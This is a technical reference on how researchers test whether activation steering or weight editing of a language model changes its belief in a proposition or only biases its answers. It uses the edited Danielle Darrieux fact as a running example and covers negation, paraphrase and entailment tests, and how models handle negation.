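# Negation, paraphrase and entailment tests of whether steering changes what a language model believes

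## What does it mean to steer a model toward a proposition?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Researchers can change those probabilities by adding numbers to the network's intermediate calculations while it runs, or by rewriting some of its weights, the values it learned in training. If they want the model to accept a particular claim, they usually check whether it then outputs that claim. In negation, paraphrase and entailment tests, they also check whether the model rejects the opposite claim, answers the same way when the wording changes, and accepts what follows from the claim.

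A stock example is an edit that changes the mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux, a French film actress, from French to English. It is record number 0 in CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 records for testing methods that rewrite a model's facts, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. After a successful edit, the model completes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English". That completion alone doesn't show whether the model now believes it. The edit may have changed what the model has stored about her, or it may have tied the word "English" so tightly to the name "Darrieux" that the model produces it whatever the rest of the sentence means. When Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) added a "not" to the end of the prompt in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, edited models often still produced "English".

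The target proposition, p, is the claim that an intervention is meant to make the model accept. Here p is the claim that Darrieux's mother tongue was English.

### Activations, probes and steering vectors

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and sends it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. It is the sum of the original token vector and the output of every layer so far. The stream does no processing itself, but carries each layer's output to later layers. It is a few hundred numbers wide in small models and can reach tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the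 final position into probabilities for the next token. An activation is the set of numbers at one place in this computation, such as the residual stream at layer 15 over the last word of a sentence.

A linear probe is a small classifier that reads activations. The experimenter runs the model on sentences with known truth values, stores the activation h for each, and fits a list of weights θ so that

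P(true) = σ(θ·h),

where σ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, trained one such probe for every attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) of the model LLaMA-7B, using true and false answers to questions about common misconceptions. The best probe classified 83.3% of held-out examples correctly, while many others did no better than chance.

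A probe's high accuracy shows that the activation contains something correlated with truth, but not that it is truth itself or that the model uses it. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that on any dataset of settled claims, truth coincides with other properties, such as being both true and easy to verify online.

Steering writes to the activations that a probe only reads. In its commonest form, the experimenter picks a layer and adds a fixed vector v to the residual stream there:

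h' = h + αv.

The number α sets the strength of the steering, and a negative α steers in the opposite direction. The later layers then process h' as if the model had computed it without steering.

Experimenters usually compute v as a difference of means. They collect activations from two contrasting groups of texts, average each group, and subtract one average from the other: v = μ⁺ − μ⁻. As an invented example, suppose activations had only two coordinates, and true sentences averaged (3, 1) while false ones averaged (1, 1). Then v = (2, 0). Adding v with α = 1 to a false sentence's activation of (0.5, 4) gives (2.5, 4), which is close to the true sentences' average on the first coordinate and unchanged on the second.

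One could also steer along θ, the direction that a probe has learned. Marks and Tegmark (2023) explain in *The Geometry of Truth* why θ can differ from the difference of means. If another feature's direction is not orthogonal to the truth direction, a probe fitted by logistic regression tilts away from the truth direction to reduce interference from that feature. This helps the probe classify but makes θ a worse direction for steering. The difference of means avoids the tilt when the other feature varies independently of truth.

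When the other feature does not vary independently, subtraction does not remove it, because v contains everything that differs on average between the two groups. For example, in Marks and Tegmark's plain sentences about cities, such as "The city of Paris is in France", truth has a correlation of 0.85 with the probability that LLaMA-2-70B gives to the text. When "not" is inserted, the correlation is −0.63, because "France" is still the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in". A vector built only from the plain sentences could therefore represent how likely the words are to occur together instead of whether the sentence is true.

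### Five ways to push a model toward a claim

Some steering vectors are meant to represent truth in general. A truth direction is a direction in activation space along which a model's representations of true and false statements separate. It contains nothing about Darrieux, so to use it on p, the experimenter adds it while the model processes a sentence that expresses p, then checks whether the model rates that sentence as true.

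Other vectors favour a single answer or label, sometimes unintentionally. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) studied small models that had to label inferences "entailment" or "contradiction" and almost never chose "contradiction". They subtracted the average activation on failures from the average on successes, scaled the result to length 1 and added it at a late layer with α = 1.5. But on the items where the models had been failing, success correlated almost perfectly with the label "contradiction", so the resulting vector almost inevitably picked up the label. A Darrieux version would contrast runs in which the model answered "true" with runs in which it answered "false", whatever the statements were about.

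A fact edit changes a model's weights. Meng and colleagues represent a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Darrieux, mother tongue, French). Their method, ROME, treats one weight matrix W in a middle layer as a memory that returns a stored value for each key. The key k* is the average of the activations at the last token of the subject's name when the name follows a range of random opening texts. ROME then searches for a value v* that, when placed at that point, makes the model complete the prompt with "English". Finally, it makes a small rank-one change to W so that the new matrix Ŵ satisfies Ŵk* = v* and changes the values returned for other stored keys as little as possible. Words that come after the name in the sentence, including "not", don't affect the key.

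Finetuning on synthetic documents also changes a model's weights, through ordinary training. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) start with a several-paragraph description of a world where the claim is true. A language model then writes 40,000 documents set in that world, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and the researchers train the target model on these and 40,000 ordinary web texts. For the Darrieux example, the documents might be biographies, interviews and film reviews that mention an English-speaking childhood. Both this method and ROME are forms of fact editing, which means changing a model's weights so that it states a chosen fact.

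The simplest intervention puts the claim in the prompt and leaves the network unchanged. *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) reproduces such a prompt for the Darrieux case. It starts with worked examples that use invented mother tongues, then states the new fact that hers is English, and then asks the question. Such a prompt is a useful comparison because any model that can follow instructions can repeat what it has just read.

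| Intervention | What it changes | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Truth direction | Activations, toward "true" in general | While the experimenter keeps adding the vector |
| Vector for one answer or label | Activations, toward one output | While the experimenter keeps adding the vector |
| Weight edit of one fact | A small set of weights, located through the subject's name | Until someone restores or retrains the weights |
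| Finetuning on synthetic documents | Weights, through training on many texts | Until someone restores or retrains the weights |
| Prompt that asserts the fact | Only the input text | While the text stays in the model's context |

A weight edit is present in every later conversation, so an experimenter can ask the edited model anything at any time, but a steering vector acts only where the experimenter adds it. Someone who steers during the question about p but not during the question about its negation has tested two different models. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that even a fixed vector's effects depend on the activation it is added to and on what the later layers do with the sum. The same value of α can therefore have a strong effect on one question and a weak effect on the next.

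### Sentences, propositions and answer tokens

The sentences "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue was English" and "English was the first language of Danielle Darrieux" express the same proposition, since whatever makes one true makes the other true. The experimenter infers the model's judgement on that proposition from a separate answer token, such as "English" in a completion, "true" in a fact-check, "yes" in a question, or "B" in a multiple-choice test.

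An intervention can act on any of these, and a single question format rarely shows which. They are hardest to tell apart in the completion format, because "English" is both part of the claim and the token used to report it. Liu and colleagues separate the two by asking edited models whether the full statement about Darrieux is true or false, so the correct reply no longer contains the edited word. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) addresses the same problem by changing what the answer labels mean. Its experiments extract a vector while A, B and C stand for entailment, neutral and contradiction, then apply it under the five other assignments of the letters to those meanings. If the vector encodes a meaning, it should favor whichever letter now stands for that meaning, whereas a vector that encodes the letter A should still favor A.

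The tests rely on four logical relations, all of which the Darrieux case can illustrate.

The negation of p is the claim that it is not the case that Darrieux's mother tongue was English. Exactly one of p and its negation is true. "Her mother tongue was German" conflicts with p but isn't its negation, because both would be false of a native French speaker. Negation also changes a sentence's polarity, which is whether it affirms or denies something. Polarity is separate from truth, and in this example the denial is true of the real Darrieux.

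A paraphrase expresses the same proposition in other words. CounterFact's rewordings are looser. *Knowledge Graph Enhanced Large Language Model Editing* (2024) gives "Where Danielle Darrieux is from, people speak the language of" as a paraphrase of the edited prompt, and the full record in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023) includes one that ends "Danielle Darrieux spoke the language". A child of English-speaking parents in Bordeaux would have English as a mother tongue but come from a place where people speak French. A model that accepted p could complete either prompt with "French" without contradicting itself.

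A proposition p entails another claim q when q must be true if p is. That Darrieux's mother tongue was English entails that she learned some English as a child, but not that she came from England, although edited models tend to add that. *SWEA* (2024) compares what the model GPT-J wrote about her birthplace after edits by several methods. The answers include London, Oxford and, for one method, France. London fits well with English being her mother tongue, so it is some evidence that the edit affected more than the one prompt. But France is also compatible with it, and a test that marked France as a failure would be measuring the model's guesses about which facts usually go together.

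If p entails q, then not-q entails not-p, which is called the contrapositive. For example, if Darrieux learned no English as a child, English could not be her mother tongue. The converse, that q entails p, does not follow, because many children learn English as a second language.

### Answer bias and revised belief

There are two possible explanations when an intervention makes a model affirm p. The first is answer bias, a push toward a particular output, such as a word, a label or "yes", whatever the question means. The model scores each token t by taking the dot product of the final activation and that token's vector w_t. Adding αv at the very end of the network therefore raises the score of t by α(w_t·v), regardless of the question (leaving aside a rescaling step). Yuan and Vlachos describe late-layer steering as a bias of this type. A bias can also be narrower and depend on the subject,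 for example by making "English" more likely in any sentence that mentions "Darrieux".

The second explanation is a revised belief, meaning a change that shows up coherently in the model's answers about p, its negation, its rewordings and its consequences. Meng and colleagues made a similar distinction early on, writing on their project's web page that "knowing differs from saying". They give two marks of knowing: the change should carry over to other wordings and contexts, and it should leave other facts alone. Neither mark involves negation, so an association between "Darrieux" and "English" that ignored every other word in the sentence could satisfy both. Liu and colleagues set out to expose this gap.

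"Belief" here means a coherent pattern of answers and use, with no claim that the model experiences anything. The word still covers several ideas. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) takes up a definition by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, under which a model believes P if it consistently outputs P, or text of similar content, when asked directly. This definition is easy to meet, and a strong enough bias might be sufficient. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) use "belief" to mean the weight a model gives to a hidden concept, such as a personality it might adopt. In their account, examples in the prompt add evidence for the concept, and steering shifts its prior odds. This predicts the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B very well, but a model can lean toward a persona without holding any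 consistent view about a proposition.

Herrmann and Levinstein require more, counting an internal representation as belief-like to the degree that it is accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects, and used by the model in producing its output. They doubt that behaviour alone can reveal stable beliefs in a language model, and would look inside it. The implanted claim about Darrieux is deliberately false, so accuracy is of little help, and coherence and use matter most. A model uses the claim if the claim affects its output in tasks that never ask about it. For example, a model planning a London film festival, with Darrieux as a guest and a budget for interpreters, doesn't need to state her mother tongue. But if it has accepted p, its plan should not include an interpreter for her.

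## Which answers would show a changed belief, and which only a pushed answer?

After a steered model says "yes" to the claim that Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue was English, the experimenter must also ask questions that a model with a changed belief would answer differently from a model with only an answer bias. The obvious first test is to ask about the claim's negation, which a model that now believes the claim should reject.

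The common shift and opposed shift defined below are this reference's own measures, and the probabilities in the worked examples are invented. The rules of probability behind them are standard.

### Why log-odds

Let P(s) be the probability that the model answers "yes" to statement s, counting only "yes" and "no" as answers. The log-odds of "yes" are

L(s) = ln[P(s) / (1 − P(s))].

L(s) is 0 when the two answers are equally likely and positive when "yes" is more likely. Δ(s) is L(s) with steering minus L(s) without steering.

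The same push changes a probability by different amounts depending on where the model started, though probabilities would be easier to read than log-odds. Adding 2 to the log-odds raises a probability of 0.10 to 0.45, but raises a probability of 0.85 only to 0.98.

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) gives a reason to expect pushes to add up on the log-odds scale. In its simplified model of a network, steering with strength α multiplies the probability of each token z by exp(αM(z)), where M(z) reflects how strongly the vector favours that token. The probabilities are then rescaled to sum to 1, but the rescaling cancels out of the ratio between "yes" and "no", which leaves

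new L(s) = old L(s) + α[M(yes) − M(no)].

The added term is the same for every statement s. A vector that only added this term could not make a model accept p and reject not-p, because it would move both answers equally. Later layers have to combine the vector with the statement's meaning for the two answers to move by different amounts.

The persona experiments of Bigelow and colleagues fit this picture only within a limited range of steering strengths. The log-odds rose roughly linearly with steering strength between −3 and 3 for three personas, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for two others. Very strong steering pushes activations outside the range where their account applies.

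L(s) compares "yes" only with "no", so it yields a number even when the model has stopped giving either answer. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which tests whether models notice concepts that experimenters inject into their activations, reports such incoherent replies at high injection strengths. An experimenter should therefore also record the total probability of "yes" and "no".

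### Common shift and opposed shift

Exactly one of p and not-p is true, so a coherent model's probabilities for them sum to 1. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) uses this rule as one of its checks on edited models. In log-odds, the rule is L(not-p) = −L(p). If a model satisfies it before and after an intervention, the log-odds of p and not-p must move by equal amounts in opposite directions.

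Real answers will rarely do exactly that, so it helps to split the movement into two parts:

common shift = [Δ(p) + Δ(not-p)] / 2

opposed shift = [Δ(p) − Δ(not-p)] / 2.

The common shift plus the opposed shift equals Δ(p), and the common shift minus the opposed shift equals Δ(not-p). If steering only pushes the model toward "yes", the opposed shift is zero. If steering changes the model's view coherently, the common shift is zero, and the opposed shift is positive if the model moved toward p.

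In the example below, steering raises "yes" to p from 0.10 to 0.80 in both cases. Only the answers about not-p differ.

| | "Yes" to p | "Yes" to not-p | Common shift | Opposed shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered baseline | 0.10 | 0.85 | | |
| Steered, not-p falls | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 3.35 |
| Steered, not-p rises | 0.80 | 0.99 | 3.22 | 0.36 |

The log-odds of "yes" to p rise from −2.20 to 1.39, so Δ(p) is 3.58. When "yes" to not-p falls to 0.20, its log-odds fall from 1.73 to −1.39, a change of −3.12. Half the sum of 3.58 and −3.12 is 0.23, and half the difference is 3.35. When "yes" to not-p rises to 0.99 instead, its log-odds increase by 2.86, so half the sum is 3.22 and half the difference is 0.36.

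The leftover 0.23 in the coherent case comes from a slight gain in coherence, not from bias. The probabilities summed to 0.95 at baseline and to 1 after steering, so the two answers moved by slightly different amounts.

*Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) uses a related score for linear probes that read truth from activations. It averages over a statement's affirmed and denied forms: ½[1 − P(not-p) + P(p)]. Adding the same amount to both probabilities leaves the score unchanged, which removes some bias. But a bias that adds equally to the log-odds won't usually add equally to the probabilities. In the example, the score rises from 0.125 to 0.405 even though the model ends up answering "yes" to both p and not-p, because P(not-p) started at 0.85 and had little room to rise.

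Unrelated questions can check for a general push toward "yes", but they won't reveal a bias confined to one subject. *Emergent Introspective Awareness* injected its vectors into Claude Opus 4.1 during unrelated questions that the model would normally answer "no", and found no rise in "yes" answers. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) repeated the check on Qwen and Llama models with much the same result. The largest rise was in Qwen's answers to "Do you have a special interest in fruits?", which reached 22.7% "yes". But "yes" became far more common on absurd questions closer to the topic of the experiment. The negation of p has the same subject and nearly the same words as p, so it's a much stricter control.

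Bigelow and colleagues balance their questions. Each persona comes with 1,000 statements, and the answer that fits the persona is "Yes" for half and "No" for the other half. Steering that only pushed the model toward "Yes" would make its answers fit the persona more often on the first half but less often on the second. This works well for a trait with hundreds of relevant questions, but for a single fact the experimenter has to write the opposing question.

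A bias toward whichever answer is already more probable can still produce a perfect opposed shift. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports experiments with the model Gemma-3-4B-PT in which a fixed vector, built to favour correct answers, favoured the leading answer even when that answer was wrong. Suppose such a vector adds 2 to the log-odds of the leading answer, and the model's baseline probability of "yes" is 0.60 for p and 0.40 for not-p. Steering then raises "yes" to 0.92 for p and lowers it to 0.08 for not-p. The common shift is 0 and the opposed shift is 2, although the vector contains nothing about Darrieux. Choosing a p that the model clearly rejects at baseline avoids this problem, because the same vector would then make the model reject p more firmly.

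The negation test also works only if the model understands "not", which many models handle badly even without steering. If a model ignores the word, steering will make it more likely to agree with both the statement and its negation, even when its belief has really changed. Its unsteered answers to the same pair show whether the test can work.

### Where to put the vector

A steering vector acts only at the tokens where the experimenter adds it, so a poor choice of tokens can make the negation test give the wrong result.

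A genuine truth direction can produce the same large common shift as a push toward "yes". If an experimenter adds such a direction over the tokens of "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue was English", the model comes to treat that sentence as true. If the experimenter instead adds it, in a separate run, over the tokens of "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue was not English", the model moves toward treating the denial as true. "Yes" therefore goes up for both p and not-p, because the vector moves whichever sentence it is added to toward "true".

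Adding the vector at the last position before the answer doesn't help distinguish a changed belief from a pushed answer. The model has already read the question by then, so a vector that represents "the claim in question is true" supports p when the question asks about p, and not-p when it asks about not-p.

The steering vector must be applied to the sentence expressing p while the question changes. The experimenter puts that sentence in the prompt, steers only its tokens, and follows it with an unsteered question, about p in one run and about not-p in the other. A transformer passes information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the steered sentence can still affect the answer. Because both runs apply the same intervention to the same words, they test the same steered model. If the vector made the model treat p as true, the model should become less likely to answer "yes" to not-p. If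 the vector only pushed the model toward "yes", and that push affected the answer to the question, "yes" should become more likely in both runs.

Schouten and colleagues use this arrangement to test inference rather than negation. In one item, the question is whether New York's shortest period of daylight comes in December or June. The prompt gives two premises, that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is in winter there, and labels each "correct" or "incorrect". A possible answer, the hypothesis, follows. In layers 8 to 14 of Llama2-13b, the researchers moved the activations at each premise's label and the full stop after it, but not those at the hypothesis. A probe showed that the activations at the hypothesis then moved along the same direction, in the expected way. The probe reads an internal state, so finding out whether the model's answers also changed would require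 collecting those answers.

If the prompt states p, a model may accept p just because the prompt asserts it, and its "yes" to p might then be near the ceiling before any steering. Schouten and colleagues avoided this by steering against the text, moving premises labelled "correct" toward false and premises labelled "incorrect" toward true. For Darrieux, the prompt would call the claim about English incorrect, and the vector would push that claim toward true. The baseline is the same prompt without the vector, so any movement toward p comes from the steering.

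### Rewordings and swapped answer keys

*Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase et al., 2021) measures paraphrase consistency as the share of pairs of equivalent questions that a model answers the same way. In one pair, the questions are which team Ali Kanaan plays for and which team he is associated with. Before any editing, the models tested, which had around 100 million parameters, gave matching answers to 69.5% of pairs in one dataset and 25.8% in another. An edited model that answers two wordings differently may therefore have been inconsistent before the edit.

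A model can also easily be consistent across rewordings without believing its answers. A model that says "yes" to everything is perfectly consistent, as is one that produces "English" whenever "Darrieux" appears. When the same researchers corrected wrong answers, consistency on those questions rose from 61% to 95% in the first dataset and from 25% to 85% in the second. The edits clearly affected more than one exact wording, but the model could have learned either a fact or a stock response.

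Rewordings are more informative when they drop the words that a bias could attach to. Herrmann and Levinstein's example is "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", which describe the same situation with different relation words. For Darrieux, one could ask whether the star of *The Earrings of Madame de…* grew up speaking the language of Shakespeare. This question contains neither "Darrieux" nor "English", so an association between those two words should have little effect on the answer. A "no" would be hard to interpret, though, because the model might be unable to identify the film's star, so it first needs to answer the same kind of question correctly about her real mother tongue.

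A swapped answer key gives the answer letters new meanings while the steering vector stays the same. This tests whether steering favours a meaning or the symbol that stood for it. Each letter also sits in a fixed row of the list, so steering could be favouring the row instead. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* therefore varies the row order separately, and replaces the letters with X, Y and Z or with numbers. Six keys, three sets of symbols and six row orders make 108 versions of each question. A condition counts only if the model passes a check that it understands the key, with a threshold of 80%.

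For the Darrieux claim, the experimenter would build the vector with A meaning "true" and B meaning "false", then swap the two meanings. This detects a push toward the letter A. It doesn't detect a general tendency to agree, because a model that agrees with anything will pick whichever letter now means "true". It also doesn't detect a word association, because if "Darrieux" and "English" together make a sentence look true, the model can answer "true" with either letter.

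### What should follow from p

Let q be the claim that Darrieux learned some English as a child, which p entails. A model that has come to accept p should become more confident of q, but q may have been fairly likely anyway. By the law of total probability,

P(q) = P(q|p)·P(p) + P(q|not-p)·[1 − P(p)],

where P(q|p) is the probability of q on the supposition that p is true. Write this equation once for the unsteered model and once for the steered one, keep the two conditional probabilities the same, and subtract:

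ΔP(q) = ΔP(p)·[P(q|p) − P(q|not-p)].

Here ΔP is a change in probability, not in log-odds. Suppose P(q|p) is 0.95, because the model assigns a small probability to exceptions, and P(q|not-p) is 0.30, because some French children learn English. At baseline P(p) is 0.10, so P(q) is 0.095 + 0.27 = 0.365. When steering raises P(p) to 0.80, P(q) should become 0.76 + 0.06 = 0.82. This is a rise of 0.455, which matches the formula's 0.70 × 0.65.

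The weak point is the assumption that the conditional probabilities stay fixed. Philosophers call this assumption rigidity, and it also underlies Jeffrey conditioning, a rule for revising beliefs when new evidence makes something more likely without making it certain. *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning* notes that Richard Jeffrey, who proposed the rule, denied that rigidity holds in general. There is no reason to expect it to hold when a vector is added to a network. For example, an intervention could damage what the model knows about how children learn languages, and P(q) would then miss the predicted value even if the model had accepted p. The experimenter can check for this by measuring P(q|p) and P(q|not-p) with and without steering.

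These conditional probabilities are hard to measure. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* predicts the consequences of an edit with a sum of the same form. For example, it adds up the chance that someone is an architect over all the places where that person might have studied. To know the right conditional probabilities, the researchers built an artificial world. They generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences, trained an 83-million-parameter model on them from scratch, and calculated the probabilities by counting. Nobody can do that for a model trained on much of the internet.

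One can state p in the prompt, ask about q, and then repeat with not-p. But the answer might change just because some text came first. Schouten and colleagues therefore also try premises made of random characters and premises on unrelated matters, neither of which should change the answer. They also check that denying a supporting premise doesn't make the hypothesis more likely. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* is stricter about which items to use, and counts one as a test of entailment only if the model accepts both p and the rule that p implies q. If a model has never connected mother tongues with childhood, for example, its failure to infer one from the other doesn't show that its beliefs are inconsistent.

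Asking only about q would miss a push toward "yes". In the example, adding 3.58 to the log-odds of q, the same amount that p gained, would raise its probability from 0.365 to 0.95. That overshoots the predicted 0.82, but an experimenter who checks only whether the model now accepts q would count it as a pass. A better test also includes a claim that p nearly rules out, such as r, the claim that Darrieux had to learn English from scratch as an adult, with P(r|p) at 0.02 and P(r|not-p) at 0.40. At baseline r has a probability of 0.362, almost the same as q. Once P(p) reaches 0.80, r should fall to 0.096 while q rises to 0.82, whereas a push toward "yes" would raise both. Because r contains no "not", it also provides much of the benefit of the negation test for models that handle negation poorly.

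If P(q|p) equals P(q|not-p), then p has no bearing on q, and the formula predicts that confidence in q should not change. Such claims are hard to find. In 2021, Hase, Kozareva and colleagues used "A viper is venomous" as a neutral claim to pair with "A viper is a vertebrate". In 2024, *Fundamental Problems*, which has the same first author, argued that learning that a new species is a vertebrate should change one's confidence that it is venomous, by an amount that is hard to state.

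When p strictly entails q, q is true in every case where p is, so a coherent model must have P(p) ≤ P(q). If steering takes P(p) to 0.80 and leaves P(q) at 0.365, the model is incoherent regardless of the conditional probabilities it assigns. But a model that answers "yes" to everything can also satisfy this rule easily.

By the contrapositive, if q is false, p must be false too. If the experimenter steers the model toward denying that Darrieux learned any English as a child, and P(q) drops to 0.05, then P(p) can't coherently stay above 0.05. Denying p doesn't require denying q, so Hase and colleagues, in their 2021 tests on unedited models, scored entailment only where the model had got the main fact right. The models then got 85.6% of the entailed claims right, but followed the contrapositive only 16.5% of the time. The two rules are logically equivalent, but the second score covers only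 cases where a model had got the entailed claim wrong.

### What each explanation predicts

Some doubt that logic is a fair standard for language models. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that a model trained only to imitate text has no obligation to be coherent, since the text itself isn't coherent, while a model further trained to be truthful can come under that norm. This matters less for these tests, because an incoherent pattern of answers isn't a revised belief in the sense used here, whether or not the model ought to be coherent.

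Coherent answers don't prove that a belief changed, either. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that "most Westerners believe this" can follow much the same rules as "this is true". A model that was only answering within a story in which Darrieux was English could give every answer we would expect from a model whose belief had changed.

The table compares a revised belief with four rival explanations. "Yes-bias" is a tendency to agree with any statement, whatever words or letters are used to answer. "Label bias" is a push toward one symbol, here the letter A, which meant "true" when the experimenter built the vector. The negation column assumes that the vector stays on p. The last column covers both q, which p entails, and r, which p rules out.

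| Explanation | "Yes" to not-p | Rewordings of p | Swapped answer key | q and r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-bias | Rises | "Yes" | Follows the meaning "true" | Both rise |
| Label bias | Rises while A means "true" | "Yes" while A means "true" | Stays on A | Both rise while A means "true" |
| Association of "Darrieux" with "English" | Rises or stays high | "Yes" if both words appear | Follows the meaning "true" | Both rise if both words appear, otherwise neither moves |
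| Boost to the leading answer | Falls if "no" was already ahead | "Yes" where it was already ahead | Follows whichever answer leads under the new key | Each moves toward the answer that was ahead |
| Revised belief | Falls | "Yes" | Follows the meaning "true" | q rises by about the predicted amount, r falls |
| **Rivals the test can't exclude** | Boost to the leading answer, if the model already leaned toward p | All four, unless the rewordings avoid the key words, which excludes the association | Yes-bias, the association, and a boost to the leading answer | With q alone, all four; with r as well, a boost to the leading answer if q was ahead and r behind |

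## How well do language models handle negation when nothing is steered?

The negation test works only on a model that handles "not" correctly. Current models often fail to do so even without steering, and their error rate depends heavily on the form of the question.

Language models have long had trouble with negation. Kassner and Schütze (2020), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, found that the models of the time did not distinguish fill-in-the-blank questions beginning "Birds can" from those beginning "Birds cannot". Larger models did not do better at first. Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023), in *Language models are not naysayers*, found that larger models were more likely to complete negated prompts such as "An expectorant isn't a type of" with a wrong word such as "medicine". Most models did no better than chance on inference tasks that depended on a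 negation, and the exceptions had been trained to follow instructions.

Such prompts are also hard to score because almost any noun correctly completes "A robin is not a", so *What BERT is not* (2019) did not measure accuracy on them. People also show a pull toward the associated word. The paper cites a 1983 study of people reading such sentences, in which an early brain response to unexpected words was still weaker for "bird" than for "tree" after "A robin is not a".

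### Open questions

In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) avoid the scoring problem by checking whether each model's answer changes when the question is negated. They ask "What is the capital of Spain?" in one run and "What is not the capital of Spain?" in another.

The questions come from six existing benchmarks, two each on factual recall, logical reasoning and images. Fixed grammatical rules insert "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into the part of each question that asks for the answer and leave the rest unchanged. This produced 126,756 pairs of original and negated questions. The model GPT-5.6 Luna then removed every pair whose negated question was ungrammatical, was ambiguous, or negated something other than the whole original claim, leaving 105,048. "Never" accounted for 84% of the failures on the last criterion because it also brings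 in time, as in "What is never the capital of India?"

The researchers apply three measures in sequence, each only to the cases that passed the previous one. The first is accuracy on the original question. The second is the answer change rate, the share of correctly answered questions to which the model gives a different answer once the question is negated. The third is the share of those new answers that are at least the right kind of thing, such as a city, which was 87% to 98% depending on the model. However, across eight models, they repeated the original answer after negation in 37% to 71% of the cases they had first got right.

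The table gives answer change rates, in percent, for three of the models. Llama 3.1 8B cannot process images.

| Source of the questions | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Luna | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (facts, as questions) | 66.3 | 55.3 | 43.3 |
| RippleEdits (facts, as sentences to complete) | 51.0 | 43.6 | 13.5 |
| PhantomWiki (logical reasoning) | 67.0 | 39.1 | 26.8 |
| SynthWorlds (logical reasoning) | 34.9 | 31.6 | 32.2 |
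| GQA (images) | 73.7 | 61.4 | – |
| PTR (images) | 68.6 | 57.1 | – |
| Average | 60.3 | 48.0 | 28.9 |

RippleEdits was originally a test of fact editing, and its unfinished sentences resemble the prompts in CounterFact. When the prompt is negated, all three models change their answers less often on these sentences than on PopQA's questions. Unedited Llama 3.1 8B gives the same answer in more than six cases out of seven.

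A model that repeats its answer when a question is negated may not have misunderstood the negation. "What is not the capital of Spain?" is an odd question, and a model that treated the "not" as a typo would also answer "Madrid". The measure can miss errors too, because it ignores whether the new answer is correct. If a footballer later became a coach, a model that completes "His occupation is" with "footballer" and "His occupation is not" with "coach" has changed its answer, but the second answer is wrong.

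One pattern in the repetitions that matters for steering is that models repeat an answer more often when they were more confident in it, as measured by the average log-probability of its tokens. This holds on average across the six open-weight models, though the strength and shape of the relationship vary by model. One might have expected the opposite, since high confidence in an answer such as Madrid could make it clearer which answer to avoid.

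Second, models tend to give a particular answer to negated questions of a given kind, which Yoon and colleagues call negation bias. A model that tends to answer "Paris" when asked which city is not a country's capital will be right about Spain and wrong about France. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 53.2% of cases when its usual answer to negated questions differed from the original answer, and in 34.2% when the two were the same. The change rate was lower for matching answers in 42 of the 44 combinations of model and benchmark.

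### How a model processes "not"

To find out why this happens, Yoon and colleagues traced the computation inside several open-weight models, chiefly Gemma 3 12B. They mainly used activation patching. They ran the model on the plain and the negated question, copied one component's activations from one run into the other, and measured how much the model's preference between the two answers changed.

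The word "not" affects the model's reply indirectly. In layers 8 to 11, information passes from "not" to the words that specify the kind of answer, here "the capital of". In layers 22 to 25, it passes from those words and others to the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its reply. Patching the direct path from "not" to the last token moved the preference by 1.3%, compared with 21.9% for the path from the answer-type words.

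Negation changes the last token's activation in much the same way for every question. The researchers subtracted the plain question's activation from the negated question's and averaged the result over many pairs. In layer 22, the individual differences had an average cosine similarity of 0.85 with that mean, where 1 would mean that they all pointed in the same direction. They call this mean direction the negation signal. It is a difference of means, computed in the same way as most steering vectors. When they steered with it by subtracting it from the last token's activation at a single layer, the model went back to its answer to the plain question in up to 48.6% of cases.

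The later layers respond to the signal in three ways:

- Attention heads that look up the original answer weaken. One head in layer 31 normally puts 36.3% of its attention on tokens such as "Spain", but only 8.6% when the model handles the negation successfully.
- Other heads attend more to "the capital of", which keeps the reply within the right category without favouring any one city.
- Certain neurons push up a particular candidate, such as "Paris". They tend to favour the same candidates whatever the original answer was, which produces the negation bias.

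So the model weakens the lookup that would have produced "Madrid" and strengthens a stock alternative, rather than working out that the answer is Madrid and then excluding it. When it fails, the same changes occur but are too weak. The head in layer 31, for example, drops only to 17.2%. In failed cases, doubling the neurons' response to negation cut the rate of repetition from 100% to 58.6%, whereas removing the heads' lookup of the original answer cut it only to 94.9%.

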